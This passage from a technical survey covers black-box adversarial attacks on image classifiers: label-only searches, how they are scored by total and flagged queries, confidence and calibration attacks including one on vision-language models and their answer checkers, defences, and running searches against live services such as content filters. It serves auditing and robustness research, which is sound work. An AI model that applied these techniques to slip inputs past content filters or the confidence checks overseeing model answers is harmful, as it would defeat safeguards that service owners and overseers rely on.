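where *u<sub>i</sub>* is a random direction, δ is now a small step size, and φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. Nudges that cross into the wrong-label region tend to point away from the boundary on that side, and those that fall back tend to point the opposite way. Subtracting the second group from the first leaves an arrow roughly at right angles to the boundary. The attack moves along the arrow, further into the region of wrong labels, then uses binary search to return to the boundary at a point closer to the original. About 93% of its queries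 are single checks.

Discarding the scores does little harm to these estimates. If the boundary is flat at the scale of the nudges, the cosine between the averaged direction and the ideal direction is about √(2*n*/(π*d*)), for *n* nudges and *d* pixel values. With 100 queries on a 224×224 color image, which has 150,528 pixel values, the cosine is about 0.021. NES, the score-based method that queries random patterns in pairs, gets √(50/150,528), or about 0.018, from the same number of queries. Label-only search needs more queries overall because it begins far from the original image and because a label is informative only near the boundary, so the tester has to keep using queries to return there.

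### RayS

RayS is designed for the l-infinity norm. Like Square Attack, it moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount. Each direction is therefore a list of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel value, so RayS needs no gradient.

The attack starts with +1 everywhere, which brightens the whole image evenly, and measures the distance to the boundary. It then flips the signs in one half of the image and checks the label at the current distance. Suppose that distance is 0.30. If the classifier now gives the right label at 0.30, the flip hasn't helped, and the attack undoes it after a single query. If the label is still wrong, a binary search finds the new distance, perhaps 0.22, and the attack keeps later flips only if they shorten it further. After both halves, the attack moves on to quarters, eighths and so on. Checks take 36% of its queries and distance measurements take 64%.

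### What the searches cost

Debenedetti and colleagues ran all five attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They counted the queries needed to bring the median change down to an l2 norm of 10 or an l-infinity norm of 8/255 (about 0.031). They also counted *flagged* queries, which are those that receive the label the search is trying to escape. If the classifier is a content filter, these are the inputs it would catch.

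| Attack | Target distance | Median queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | l2 of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | l2 of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | l2 of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | l2 of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | l-infinity of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | l-infinity of 8/255 | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Boundary Attack needs 4,555 queries here, where the search stops once the change has an l2 norm of 10, and 1.2 million in its own paper, where the search continues to a much smaller change. A query count for a label-only search is therefore hard to interpret without the distance at which the search stopped.

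Binary searches and small perturbations around the boundary both land on each side about half the time, which explains the shares near 50%. Boundary Attack and RayS have higher shares because most of their random moves and sign flips fail, and the classifier returns the original label when they do.

Flagged queries matter when they bring penalties, such as a suspended account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose to measure cost as

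$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where *Q*<sub>total</sub> counts all queries, *c*<sub>0</sub> is the basic cost of any query, and *c*<sub>flagged</sub> is the extra cost of a flagged one. If the extra cost is 100 times the basic cost, Boundary Attack costs 388,855 units and HopSkipJump 97,052 at the l2 target. That makes Boundary Attack 4 times as expensive, compared with 2.6 times by the plain count.

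Salmani and colleagues instead use a single ratio, counting an ordinary query as 1 and a flagged query as *c*\*. The two versions agree when *c*\* = 1 + *c*<sub>flagged</sub>/*c*<sub>0</sub>, so *c*\* would be 101 in this example. The ratio doesn't affect the choice among these attacks, because at each target distance the attack with fewer total queries also has fewer flagged ones, but it does affect the budget for an audit. If the owner has agreed not to penalise the auditor's account, *c*<sub>flagged</sub> is close to zero and only the total matters. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts so that readers can apply their own weights.

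### DPAttack and searches with tens of queries

The older attacks start almost blindly, from noise, an unrelated photograph or uniform brightening. DPAttack (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*) uses the picture itself to choose a starting direction, without any queries. It cuts the picture into small square blocks, breaks each block into waves of different frequencies, and measures how much each frequency varies from block to block. It then draws random noise with the same mix of frequencies and keeps only the sign of each value.

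The idea is that networks should be most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in natural pictures, but the evidence is mixed. The correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 to 0.93 for a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network. For ResNet-50 it was above 0.9 in the two colour channels but only 0.03 in the brightness channel, which affects predictions most. The starting directions still worked well on ResNet-50, where the average l-infinity distance to the boundary was 0.078, compared with 0.363 for random noise and 0.518 for the RayS start.

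DPAttack also refines the direction differently from RayS, which cuts the image into equal parts and can split a patch of pixels that should change together. DPAttack treats each run of neighbouring values with the same sign as one unit, reducing about 150,000 values to between 6,000 and 20,000 units. It also borrows a way to save queries from ADBA, a 2025 descendant of RayS. It compares two directions at the same distance and drops the one that fails first, which avoids measuring the distance in every direction. Liu and colleagues put that measurement at about 20 queries each time.

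The table gives success rates on 200 images per model with an l-infinity budget of 0.05. CLIP, which matches pictures to written descriptions, was tested on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Query limit | ResNet-50: RayS | ADBA | DPAttack | CLIP: RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 39.5% |
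| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 50.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% | 38.0% | 49.5% | 67.5% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| 3,000 | 97.5% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 73.0% | 82.5% | 88.5% |

DPAttack's lead is largest when few queries are allowed, and on ResNet-50 it nearly disappears by 3,000 queries. The lead is also small on a WideResNet-50 trained to resist attacks, where DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of images within 1,000 queries and RayS on 44.5%.

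On ResNet-50, DPAttack's successful searches took 180 queries on average, with a median of 39. Square Attack, which uses all the scores, averaged 73 on a ResNet-50 with the same query budget. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different test images, but it suggests that an untargeted search now takes two or three times as many queries when the scores are hidden. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues compared the two kinds of access for targeted searches and found that hiding the scores increased the number of queries by a factor of over 200.

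Liu and colleagues also tested DPAttack on four commercial image-labelling services, using pictures from ImageNet:

| Service | ADBA, budget 0.05 | DPAttack, budget 0.05 | ADBA, budget 0.1 | DPAttack, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Tencent | 33% | 75% | 56% | 97% |
| Baidu | 65% | 90% | 80% | 99% |

The successful DPAttack searches averaged about 20 queries at the smaller budget and 16 at the larger one. Choosing the block size for the starting noise already takes about 15, so the success came mostly from the noise, with little searching afterwards. As with Square Attack's stripes, these results are better evidence of how the services handle a particular kind of noise than of how well the search works.

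The success rates also depend on what counts as an error. When a service returns several correct labels for one picture, noise may change only which one comes first. An auditor who repeats this test should list the acceptable labels for each picture beforehand and check the new top label against that list.

### GuidedRay and targeted searches

Targeted label-only searches often fail because they never find an image with the target label, so they have no distance to reduce. Almost any large change will produce some wrong label, but most directions never reach one particular label out of 1,000. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,000 trials on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network. The researchers took the signs of the difference between the original and a picture from some other class, then followed that direction as far as it went. Only 0.5% of these directions reached the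 target label, compared with 10.1% when the picture came from the target class.

GuidedRay therefore alters a target-class picture in many ways, such as adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or shifting its colours. For each altered picture, it uses the signs of the difference from the original as a search direction. It tests each direction with one query, at a point as far from the original as the altered picture is. If the classifier returns the target label there, GuidedRay measures the distance and passes the direction to RayS to refine. Otherwise it discards the direction, even though a different distance might have worked.

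Yuan and colleagues ran 1,000 targeted searches on each data set, giving GuidedRay one target-class picture per search. These are the success rates within 5,000 queries, with Bounce, a 2024 attack, for comparison:

| Data set and network | l-infinity budget | HopSkipJump | Bounce | RayS | GuidedRay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 51.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 16.6% | 26.1% | 3.0% | 30.4% |
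| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 0.2 | 35.5% | 29.0% | 0.0% | 40.2% |

When GuidedRay fails on ImageNet, it is almost always because it can't find a usable direction. In a separate test with up to 10,000 queries, it found one for 42.0% of images, barely more than the 40.2% on which the whole attack succeeded. More target-class pictures help, and with 30 of them the success rate within 5,000 queries rose to 77.4%. An auditor who wants to know whether diseased scans can pass as healthy should therefore collect a varied set of healthy scans before starting.

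Using a variety of directions matters more than the choice of starting class. On CIFAR-100, giving RayS a single direction from a target-class picture improved it only slightly. In untargeted searches on ImageNet, where finding a direction is easy, GuidedRay and RayS were nearly equal. They reached 93.9% and 93.4% within 5,000 queries and a budget of 0.03.

The ImageNet budget in the targeted test is four times the 0.05 used for DPAttack. It allows every pixel value to change by up to a fifth of its range, which is easy to see in a photograph. With changes that large, an auditor can't assume the true label still applies and should have a person check it.

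### Editing pictures with a diffusion model

A *diffusion model* makes pictures by removing noise in small steps. It can also edit an existing picture, by adding some noise to it and then removing the noise, which leaves a slightly different picture that still looks natural. Wang and Cullina, in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, build a label-only search on this process, called AdvDiffEdit:

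1. Add a random noise pattern, make a quick estimate of the picture that would result from removing it, and query the classifier with the estimate. Try up to 50 patterns until one gives a wrong label.
2. Adjust that pattern to bring the estimate closer to the original, keeping the label wrong.
3. Remove the noise properly and query the result. If the right label has come back, repeat from the new picture with less noise.

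If no pattern works in the first step, the search tries again with more noise. It stops at the first full edit that the classifier gets wrong.

AdvDiffEdit fooled ResNet-50 on 96.8% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using about 1,000 queries per picture. Success depended heavily on how much noise the search could add. Without the adjustment step, the success rate was 5.6% when noise was limited to 30% of the diffusion model's full schedule and 97.3% when the limit was 60%.

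AdvDiffEdit's edits make large pixel changes, with an average l2 norm of 62.1, against 71.4 for HopSkipJump and 79.6 for Boundary Attack after 1,000 queries. HopSkipJump reduced its average to 10.9 with 20,000 queries, but AdvDiffEdit cannot keep shrinking an edit once it succeeds.

These HopSkipJump figures are far worse than those of Debenedetti and colleagues, who reached a median of 10 on the same type of network with 1,752 queries. The l-infinity results also disagree. Debenedetti and colleagues reached a median change of 0.031 with 3,591 queries, but Liu and colleagues found that HopSkipJump met a looser limit of 0.05 on only 21% of images within 5,000 queries. Different starting images and settings may explain these gaps. A tester should compare attacks only within one paper or, better, run a familiar attack alongside the new one on the classifier under audit.

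The case for AdvDiffEdit is that its pictures look natural, which the image-quality scores only partly support. The edits look like photographs, but they resemble their originals less than the pictures from HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack do. On FID, which compares a whole set of pictures with the originals (lower is better), AdvDiffEdit scored 68.2, compared with 115.0 for HopSkipJump after 5,000 queries and 126.0 for Boundary Attack after 20,000. On LPIPS, which measures how different each picture looks from its own original, it scored 0.144, about three times as high as HopSkipJump (0.043) and Boundary Attack (0.052).

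The edited pictures also fooled three other networks 59.5% of the time on average, compared with 7.1% for HopSkipJump and 8.2% for Boundary Attack. Wang and Cullina take this as a sign that the edits affect features that many networks rely on. But some edits may also change what the picture shows, and several networks would then agree on a new label because it is right. Neither image-quality score distinguishes these explanations. The edits also aren't held to a small perturbation budget that would guarantee the original label, so an oracle must confirm each error found this way.

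## Turning a misclassification into a confident one

Most of the searches described so far end close to the decision boundary, where the classifier gives its wrong answer with little confidence. An auditor who wants errors with confidence above a threshold such as 0.9 has to move the input further past the boundary, which takes more queries and often a larger change to the original input.

### Confidence just past the boundary

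The two leading classes are tied at the boundary, so neither can have a probability above 0.5. Past the boundary, confidence depends on how far the wrong class's logit leads the next highest. Call this lead the *logit gap*, *m*. With *K* classes, the confidence *p* lies between two limits:

$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-m}} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

The lower limit applies when all the other classes are tied, and the upper limit when one rival holds nearly all the remaining probability. With two classes the limits are equal, and a confidence of 0.9 requires a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. With 1,000 classes, a gap of 2.2 can occur with a confidence below 0.01, and guaranteeing 0.9 requires a gap of 9.1.

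Many attacks that flip a label leave the classifier's confidence in the wrong label well below a high threshold. *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020) describes a search that altered one pixel in tissue images, which a network scored for signs of cell division (mitosis). Of 3,749 attempts to make mitosis look normal, 91% brought the mitosis score below 0.5, but only 24% brought it below 0.05, a confidence above 0.95 in "normal". Of 205 attempts to make normal tissue look like mitosis, 84% flipped the label and none reached 0.95. In total, 3,580 attempts flipped the label, and 895 of those produced a confidence above 0.95.

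### Objectives that reward confidence

One remedy is to require a margin. Carlini and Wagner built this into their white-box attack, whose loss *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) writes as

$$L(x) = \max\Bigl(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x) - z_t(x),\; -\kappa\Bigr)$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the logit of class *i* and *t* is the wrong label targeted by the search. The loss falls until the logit of *t* exceeds every other logit by κ. At κ = 0, moving past the decision boundary does not lower the loss any further. A tester who receives probabilities instead of logits can use log probabilities in the same loss.

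Another remedy is to maximise the probability of the wrong class directly. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, use the objective

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x + \delta)$$

where ε is the perturbation budget and *y* the true class. This differs from minimising the true class's probability, as SimBA does. Suppose one altered image leaves the true class at 0.02 and the strongest wrong class at 0.30, and another leaves them at 0.08 and 0.91. A search that minimises the true class prefers the first image, although only the second is a confident error. Stutz and colleagues used their objective in white-box attacks and in several score-based ones, including Square Attack.

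The simplest way to make a misclassification confident is to continue the attack with the same margin loss after the label flips. A wrong class that leads the true class by at least 0.9 must itself have a probability of at least 0.9. When a tester has many images and a fixed number of queries, *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes a tool for combining attacks, recommends spending the queries on images whose errors are still below the confidence threshold. If two altered versions of an image both fool the classifier, the tester should keep the one with the higher confidence.

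How much more the image must visibly change to make an error confident depends on the search method. SimBA's changes grow with every step it keeps. If a label flips after 100 kept steps of 0.2 and the confidence passes 0.9 after another 125, the upper bound on the change's l2 norm rises from 2.0 to 3.0. Square Attack in l-infinity uses its whole budget from the start, so extra confidence takes more queries but no larger change per pixel. If the budget is too small to reach the confidence threshold, the tester has to increase it. Ilyas and colleagues got Google Cloud Vision to label a photograph of skiers "dog" with a score of 91%, using an l-infinity budget of 0.1, twice the budget in their ImageNet tests.

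High-confidence examples also tend to fool other models more often, according to *CAAD 2018* (2018), which describes an attack built on several networks. Carlini and Wagner used this property to break defensive distillation with examples carried over from another model. But extra confidence can make an altered input easier to detect by means other than a confidence check. In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), an attack with κ = 0 got past a density detector, which measures how close an input lies to familiar data, but failed a simple confidence check. When κ was increased to 5 to raise confidence, none of the attack's images got past the density detector.

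Estimates of the extra queries come from Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, whose attacks on confidence appear in more detail below. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, took images that a classifier had labelled with about 80% or 90% confidence and tried to move the score by 10 percentage points without changing the label. On CIFAR-100, the average numbers of queries were:

| Network | Start | Queries to lower by 10 points | Queries to raise by 10 points |
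|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 90% | 8.5 | 36.5 |
| Vision transformer | 80% | 8.8 | 55.8 |
| Vision transformer | 90% | 20.0 | 883.7 |

Softmax explains part of the asymmetry. With two classes, going from 0.90 down to 0.80 reduces the logit gap by 0.8, while going from 0.90 up to 0.99 increases it by 2.4. The last figure in the table may rest on very few completed searches, since its average and median are identical. The labels in this test were mostly right, so the figures are only a rough guide to how hard it is to raise a classifier's confidence in a wrong label.

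### When the classifier returns only a label

A tester who sees only labels can estimate how firmly a wrong label holds by adding noise. Ilyas and colleagues query many slightly noisy copies of the altered image and count how often the wrong label survives. When the service returns one label, their score amounts to

$$\hat S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[F(x + \mu\delta_i) = t\bigr]$$

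where *F* gives the predicted label, each value of the noise pattern δ<sub>*i*</sub> is random between −1 and 1, and μ sets the strength of the noise. If 46 of 50 copies keep the label "dog", the score is 0.92. If the service returns a ranked list, "dog" earns more points the higher it stands on the list.

The tester can then estimate gradients of this score as if the classifier had returned the score itself. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy copies per score and 50 scores per gradient estimate, so each step took 2,500 queries. Their label-only searches succeeded on 90% of 100 images with a median of 2.7 million queries, enough for about 1,080 steps.

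Noise survival measures an image's distance from the boundary relative to the noise, but only over a short range. If the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, noise of strength μ moves the image towards or away from it by a typical distance of μ/√3. Ilyas and colleagues set μ to 0.001, so about 98% of noisy copies should survive once the image is an l2 distance of just 0.0012 past the boundary. The score can hardly rise beyond that, so a tester who wants to push the image further has to use stronger noise.

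A survival rate of 0.92 does not imply a confidence of 0.92. If the service's owner changes the softmax temperature, every confidence score changes, but the labels of the noisy copies stay the same. A label-only audit can therefore show that a wrong label survived a stated amount of noise, but not that the classifier's confidence in that label passed a threshold.

The tester can also stop a label-only search early, before it gets close to the decision boundary. The resulting error is usually more confident, but the change to the input is larger.

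If a language model returns no probabilities, the tester can ask it for a confidence figure and try to lower that figure. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) reports that this changed the answers of Llama 3 and Mistral models more often than searches using labels alone. The figure helped guide the search, but it is generated text, so it can't establish that an error was confident.

### What a score of 99.9% leaves out

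Confidence scores lose detail near 1, which researchers call *saturation*. With two classes, each additional nine in the score, from 0.99 to 0.999 to 0.9999, requires the logit gap to grow by only about 2.3. A score shown as 99.9% corresponds to a gap between 6.5 and 7.6. A service that rounds to four decimal places returns 1.0000 for every gap above about 9.9. In the single-precision arithmetic that many networks use, softmax gives exactly 1 for gaps above about 17.

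Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, altered a photograph of an arctic fox in three ways so that ResNet-50 labelled it "radio", each time with a reported confidence of 1. The logits for "radio" were about 100, 500 and 4,000. Among the unaltered images in the ImageNet validation set, the highest logit for any class was about 52, and the highest for "radio" was about 23.

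An input with extreme logits can still get a low confidence score. Ozbulak and colleagues also raised the logits of two wrong classes together, keeping the gap between them small. The confidence stayed near 0.6 throughout the search, while the altered images became increasingly likely to fool a second network.

Even an exact logit gap does not give the distance to the boundary. Near the boundary, that distance is roughly the gap divided by how fast the gap grows as the image changes. If the gap grows by 10 per unit of l2 distance, an image classified with 0.999 confidence is about 0.7 past the boundary. If the gap grows by 1 per unit, an image with the same confidence is about 7 past it. An auditor who wants to report this distance should measure it separately, by moving the altered image back towards the original until the label changes.

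Saturation also leaves a score-based search without guidance, because further changes to the input have no visible effect once the score rounds to 1. Continuing would achieve little anyway, since the confidence of the error already exceeds any reasonable threshold. Owners can see the logits and may notice unnatural ones. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) proposes flagging inputs whose logits lie outside the usual range.

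### Changing the confidence and keeping the label

An attacker can also aim for a confidence shift, which moves the score and keeps the label. Obadinma and colleagues call such attempts *calibration attacks* and describe four forms:

- An *underconfidence attack* shrinks the difference between the top two probabilities.
- An *overconfidence attack* pushes the top probability towards 1.
- A *maximum miscalibration attack* raises confidence on wrong predictions and lowers it on right ones, so the attacker needs to know the true labels.
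- A *random confidence attack* picks a random target score for each image and moves the confidence towards it.

Their black-box version adapts Square Attack. At each step it alters a square of the image and keeps the change only if the confidence moves in the desired direction and the label stays the same. It leaves out Square Attack's striped starting pattern because it often flips the label. The l-infinity budget was 0.05, with at most 1,000 steps per image.

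Obadinma and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT) on 500 images from each of the CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and GTSRB (German traffic signs) data sets. The table gives the expected calibration error before and after each attack, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Network and data | Accuracy | Before | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum | Random |
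|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.540 (74) | 0.124 (16) | 0.606 (73) | 0.558 (69) |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 96.6% | 0.035 | 0.361 (334) | 0.028 (76) | 0.397 (183) | 0.344 (179) |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.396 (198) | 0.029 (12) | 0.419 (142) | 0.399 (139) |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 0.064 | 0.572 (119) | 0.043 (525) | 0.616 (105) | 0.549 (106) |
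| ViT, Caltech-101 | 96.1% | 0.137 | 0.426 (326) | 0.081 (52) | 0.415 (151) | 0.364 (129) |
| ViT, GTSRB | 94.7% | 0.040 | 0.459 (170) | 0.029 (95) | 0.519 (137) | 0.454 (130) |

The overconfidence attack is the one that produces confident errors, even though ECE fell in four of the six rows of its column. On CIFAR-100, it raised ResNet-50's average confidence from 0.916 to 0.996, while about 12% of the predictions remained wrong. Even if all the remaining doubt fell on those wrong predictions, their average confidence would be about 0.97. Such errors add little to ECE when a classifier is mostly right, and ECE can improve if the classifier was underconfident to begin with. An auditor should therefore compare the number of errors above the threshold before and after the attack.

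The low query counts for overconfidence also need careful interpretation. The attack stops when confidence passes 0.99, and it needed a median of one query in most rows, probably because many images started near that level.

Obadinma and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the ECE that an attack of this kind can cause. Let *q* be the classifier's accuracy and *K* the number of classes. In the worst case, every correct prediction has the lowest confidence a top class can have, 1/*K*. Those predictions are 100% accurate, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is 1 − 1/*K*. Every wrong prediction has a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0, which makes a gap of 1. Weighting the two groups by size gives

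$$\text{ECE}_{\max} = q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1 - q) \cdot 1 = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

For an accuracy of 0.9 and 100 classes, the limit on ECE is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.991. Only 0.1 of that comes from confident errors. The other 0.891 comes from correct predictions whose confidence has dropped, so a very high ECE after an attack mostly reflects underconfidence.

The attacks fell far short of this limit. Obadinma and colleagues attribute this to the cap on the number of steps, but their stopping rule must also contribute. The underconfidence search ends when the top two classes are nearly tied, which can happen with both probabilities close to 0.5.

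These changes are harder to detect than ordinary attacks. On CIFAR-100, one detector separated ordinary Square Attack images from clean ones with an AUC of 100%, but its AUC for the overconfidence version was 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Similar attacks may be possible on other kinds of data. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) proposes one for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, where even tiny gradient-based changes often flip the label by accident.

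### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness, at least when the attacker can compute gradients. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked four such models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three question sets. They changed only the picture, within an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and required every character of the answer to stay the same. They excluded cases where the answer changed, which were at most 1.3% for any combination of model and question set.

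They tested seven ways of reading confidence from a model, including the probability of the answer's words and small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. For each, they measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative. Before the attack, the median across the seven methods was between 0.72 and 0.83 for every combination. Afterwards it was 0.09 or lower, so wrong answers nearly always got higher confidence than right ones.

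That attacker knew which answers were right. An attacker without this knowledge can instead lower high scores and raise low ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried this on two of the seven methods and brought the measure down to between 0.26 and 0.46.

To see what this would do in use, they simulated a system that accepts only answers above a confidence threshold, set so that 10% of wrong answers on clean pictures got through. In the worst case, the attack made the system accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected.

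The results don't show that someone with only query access could do the same, because every attack on the models' own confidence used gradients, and the altered pictures did not carry over well to other models. The closest test was on a separate model that checked the first model's answers. The measure of its performance averaged 0.655 on clean pictures, 0.480 after attacks that used its scores and 0.287 after attacks that used its gradients. Queries were enough to make the checker useless, but gradients reversed its ranking more thoroughly.

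### Recalibration and adversarial training

Ordinary recalibration does little against these attacks. Temperature scaling fits one number to clean data, while the attacker changes each image separately. Obadinma and colleagues compared several defences for ResNet-50 under the maximum miscalibration attack, which produced these ECEs:

| Defence | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
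| None | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.396 |
| Adversarial training | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.160 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.504 | 0.264 | 0.324 |
| AAA | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 |

*Adversarial training* means training on altered images with their correct labels. It helped on every data set, but the adversarially trained network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 79%, compared with 88% for the undefended network. AAA adjusts the scores a service returns to mislead score-based searches, so its results may not carry over to other kinds of attack.

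Obadinma and colleagues devised compression scaling, which moves low confidence scores up into a narrow high range. This lowers the ECE because most of the damage to calibration comes from correct predictions that have lost confidence. It does not protect against confident errors, and it can create new ones by raising the scores of wrong predictions that rightly had low confidence.

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Stutz and colleagues developed, addresses confident errors directly. Half of each training batch consists of clean images and the other half of images altered to maximise the confidence of a wrong class. For an altered image, the network learns to output a mixture of the true label and an even spread over all classes:

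$$\tilde y = \lambda\,\text{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

Here onehot(*y*) puts all the probability on the true class. With ten classes, the target probability for the true class is 1 on a clean image, about 0.41 when the change uses a tenth of the budget, and 0.10 when it uses half. The system then rejects any input whose confidence is below a threshold, which is set to keep 99% of correctly classified clean images. Stutz and colleagues hoped that the network would also have low confidence on images with changes larger than, or different from, those in training.

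The error rate under attack counts only inputs that passed the threshold, and it is the worst result from seven kinds of attack. SVHN is a dataset of photographs of house numbers. The baseline is ordinary adversarial training on the same mix of clean and altered images.

| Data and attack | Ordinary adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, l-infinity 0.03 (used in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% |
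| SVHN, l-infinity 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| SVHN, l2 of 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 0.03 (used in training) | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 of 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |

The method did much better against l2 changes, which neither network had trained on, but on CIFAR-10 it gained little or nothing against l-infinity changes. It was also harder to attack, so weak tests underestimate its error rate. In the first SVHN row, the best single attack produced an error rate of 23.6%, compared with 39.1% for all the attacks together.

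*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) describes a later white-box attack that searches for confident errors using several step sizes. On SVHN, it further cut the method's measured robustness from 64.1% to 45.3% for attacks of the kind used in training, and from 62.3% to 9.1% for other attacks. On CIFAR-10, robustness fell from 43.7% to 27.7% and from 38.2% to 8.8%, respectively.

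When a system rejects uncertain inputs, an attacker can also lower the confidence of correct predictions until the system rejects them. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) criticises confidence-calibrated training and a related method for concentrating on overconfidence and often neglecting underconfidence.

There is a theoretical reason to doubt strong claims for defences that reject altered inputs. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier similarly robust to changes of size ε/2, though running the classifier would take an impractical amount of computation. When he applied this result to 14 published detectors, the claimed performance of 12 implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, which suggests that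 the original tests were too weak.

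## Running the search against a live service

Most of the searches described so far ran on networks on researchers' own machines, where a search can set every input value exactly. A live service instead accepts an image file, which it decodes, resizes and perhaps crops before running the classifier. These steps may weaken or erase a small change before it reaches the model.

### From the tester's disk to the model

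Suppose a tester has a colour photograph 896 pixels square, and the service's model takes pictures 224 pixels square. The tester usually doesn't know the model's input size.

The altered picture first loses precision when the tester saves it. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change is one level, or about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change at an l-infinity budget of 0.05 is 12.75 levels and survives rounding almost intact. A faint change spread over the whole picture may be lost. At 224 pixels square, an evenly spread change with an l2 norm below 0.76 moves each value by less than half a level, so rounding removes all of it.

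In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) tested how rounding affects 20 open-source attack tools. Fourteen had lower success rates after rounding. Eight of those fell by more than 50 percentage points, and the worst fell from 100% to 10%. Changing the settings did not help for ten of the tools. Bu and colleagues propose searching in whole pixel levels from the start, so that every query is an image that can be saved to a file.

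Rounding does even more harm to gradient estimates, because they rely on very small changes. ZOO raises and lowers a value by 0.0001, about a fortieth of a level. Both versions round to the same picture, so the service returns the same scores twice and the estimated slope is zero. NES adds a random pattern scaled by 0.001, about a quarter of a level. On a picture whose values are already whole levels, only about 5% of the values change, each by a full level. The noise test that Ilyas and colleagues use when they see only labels fails on such a picture. Its noise never exceeds a quarter of a level, so every noisy copy rounds back to the same file, and the survival rate can only be 0% or 100%. Changes of several levels avoid these problems, and SimBA's usual step of 0.2 is 51 levels.

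If the tester uploads a JPEG, compression is the next step. JPEG divides the picture into blocks 8 pixels square, describes each block as a mix of 64 waves, and rounds the strength of each wave, most heavily for the finest waves. Brightening one pixel by 12 levels changes the strength of each wave in its block by at most 3 units. At a common quality setting, the rounding steps run from 5 to about 60, so most waves round to the same values as before. Occasionally one crosses a rounding threshold and the whole block changes, which makes the scores jump. Broad, smooth changes survive compression better because they are concentrated in a few broad waves, which JPEG stores more precisely.

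A tester can avoid this loss if the service accepts uncompressed files. A Google Cloud Vision screenshot that Guo and colleagues published with SimBA shows an uploaded BMP file, a format that is normally uncompressed.

The service then shrinks the picture. If it does so by averaging, each pixel in the model's input is the mean of a tile of 4 by 4 pixels in the photograph. A change of 0.2 to one pixel reaches the model as 0.0125. Independent random changes of 0.05 to each pixel in a tile partly cancel and also leave about 0.0125, while the same change of 0.05 to every pixel in the tile reaches the model at full size. Some faster methods read only some of the pixels. Bilinear interpolation without smoothing would read 4 of the 16 pixels in each tile, so a search that measures slopes one pixel at a time would get zero for three-quarters of the pixels.

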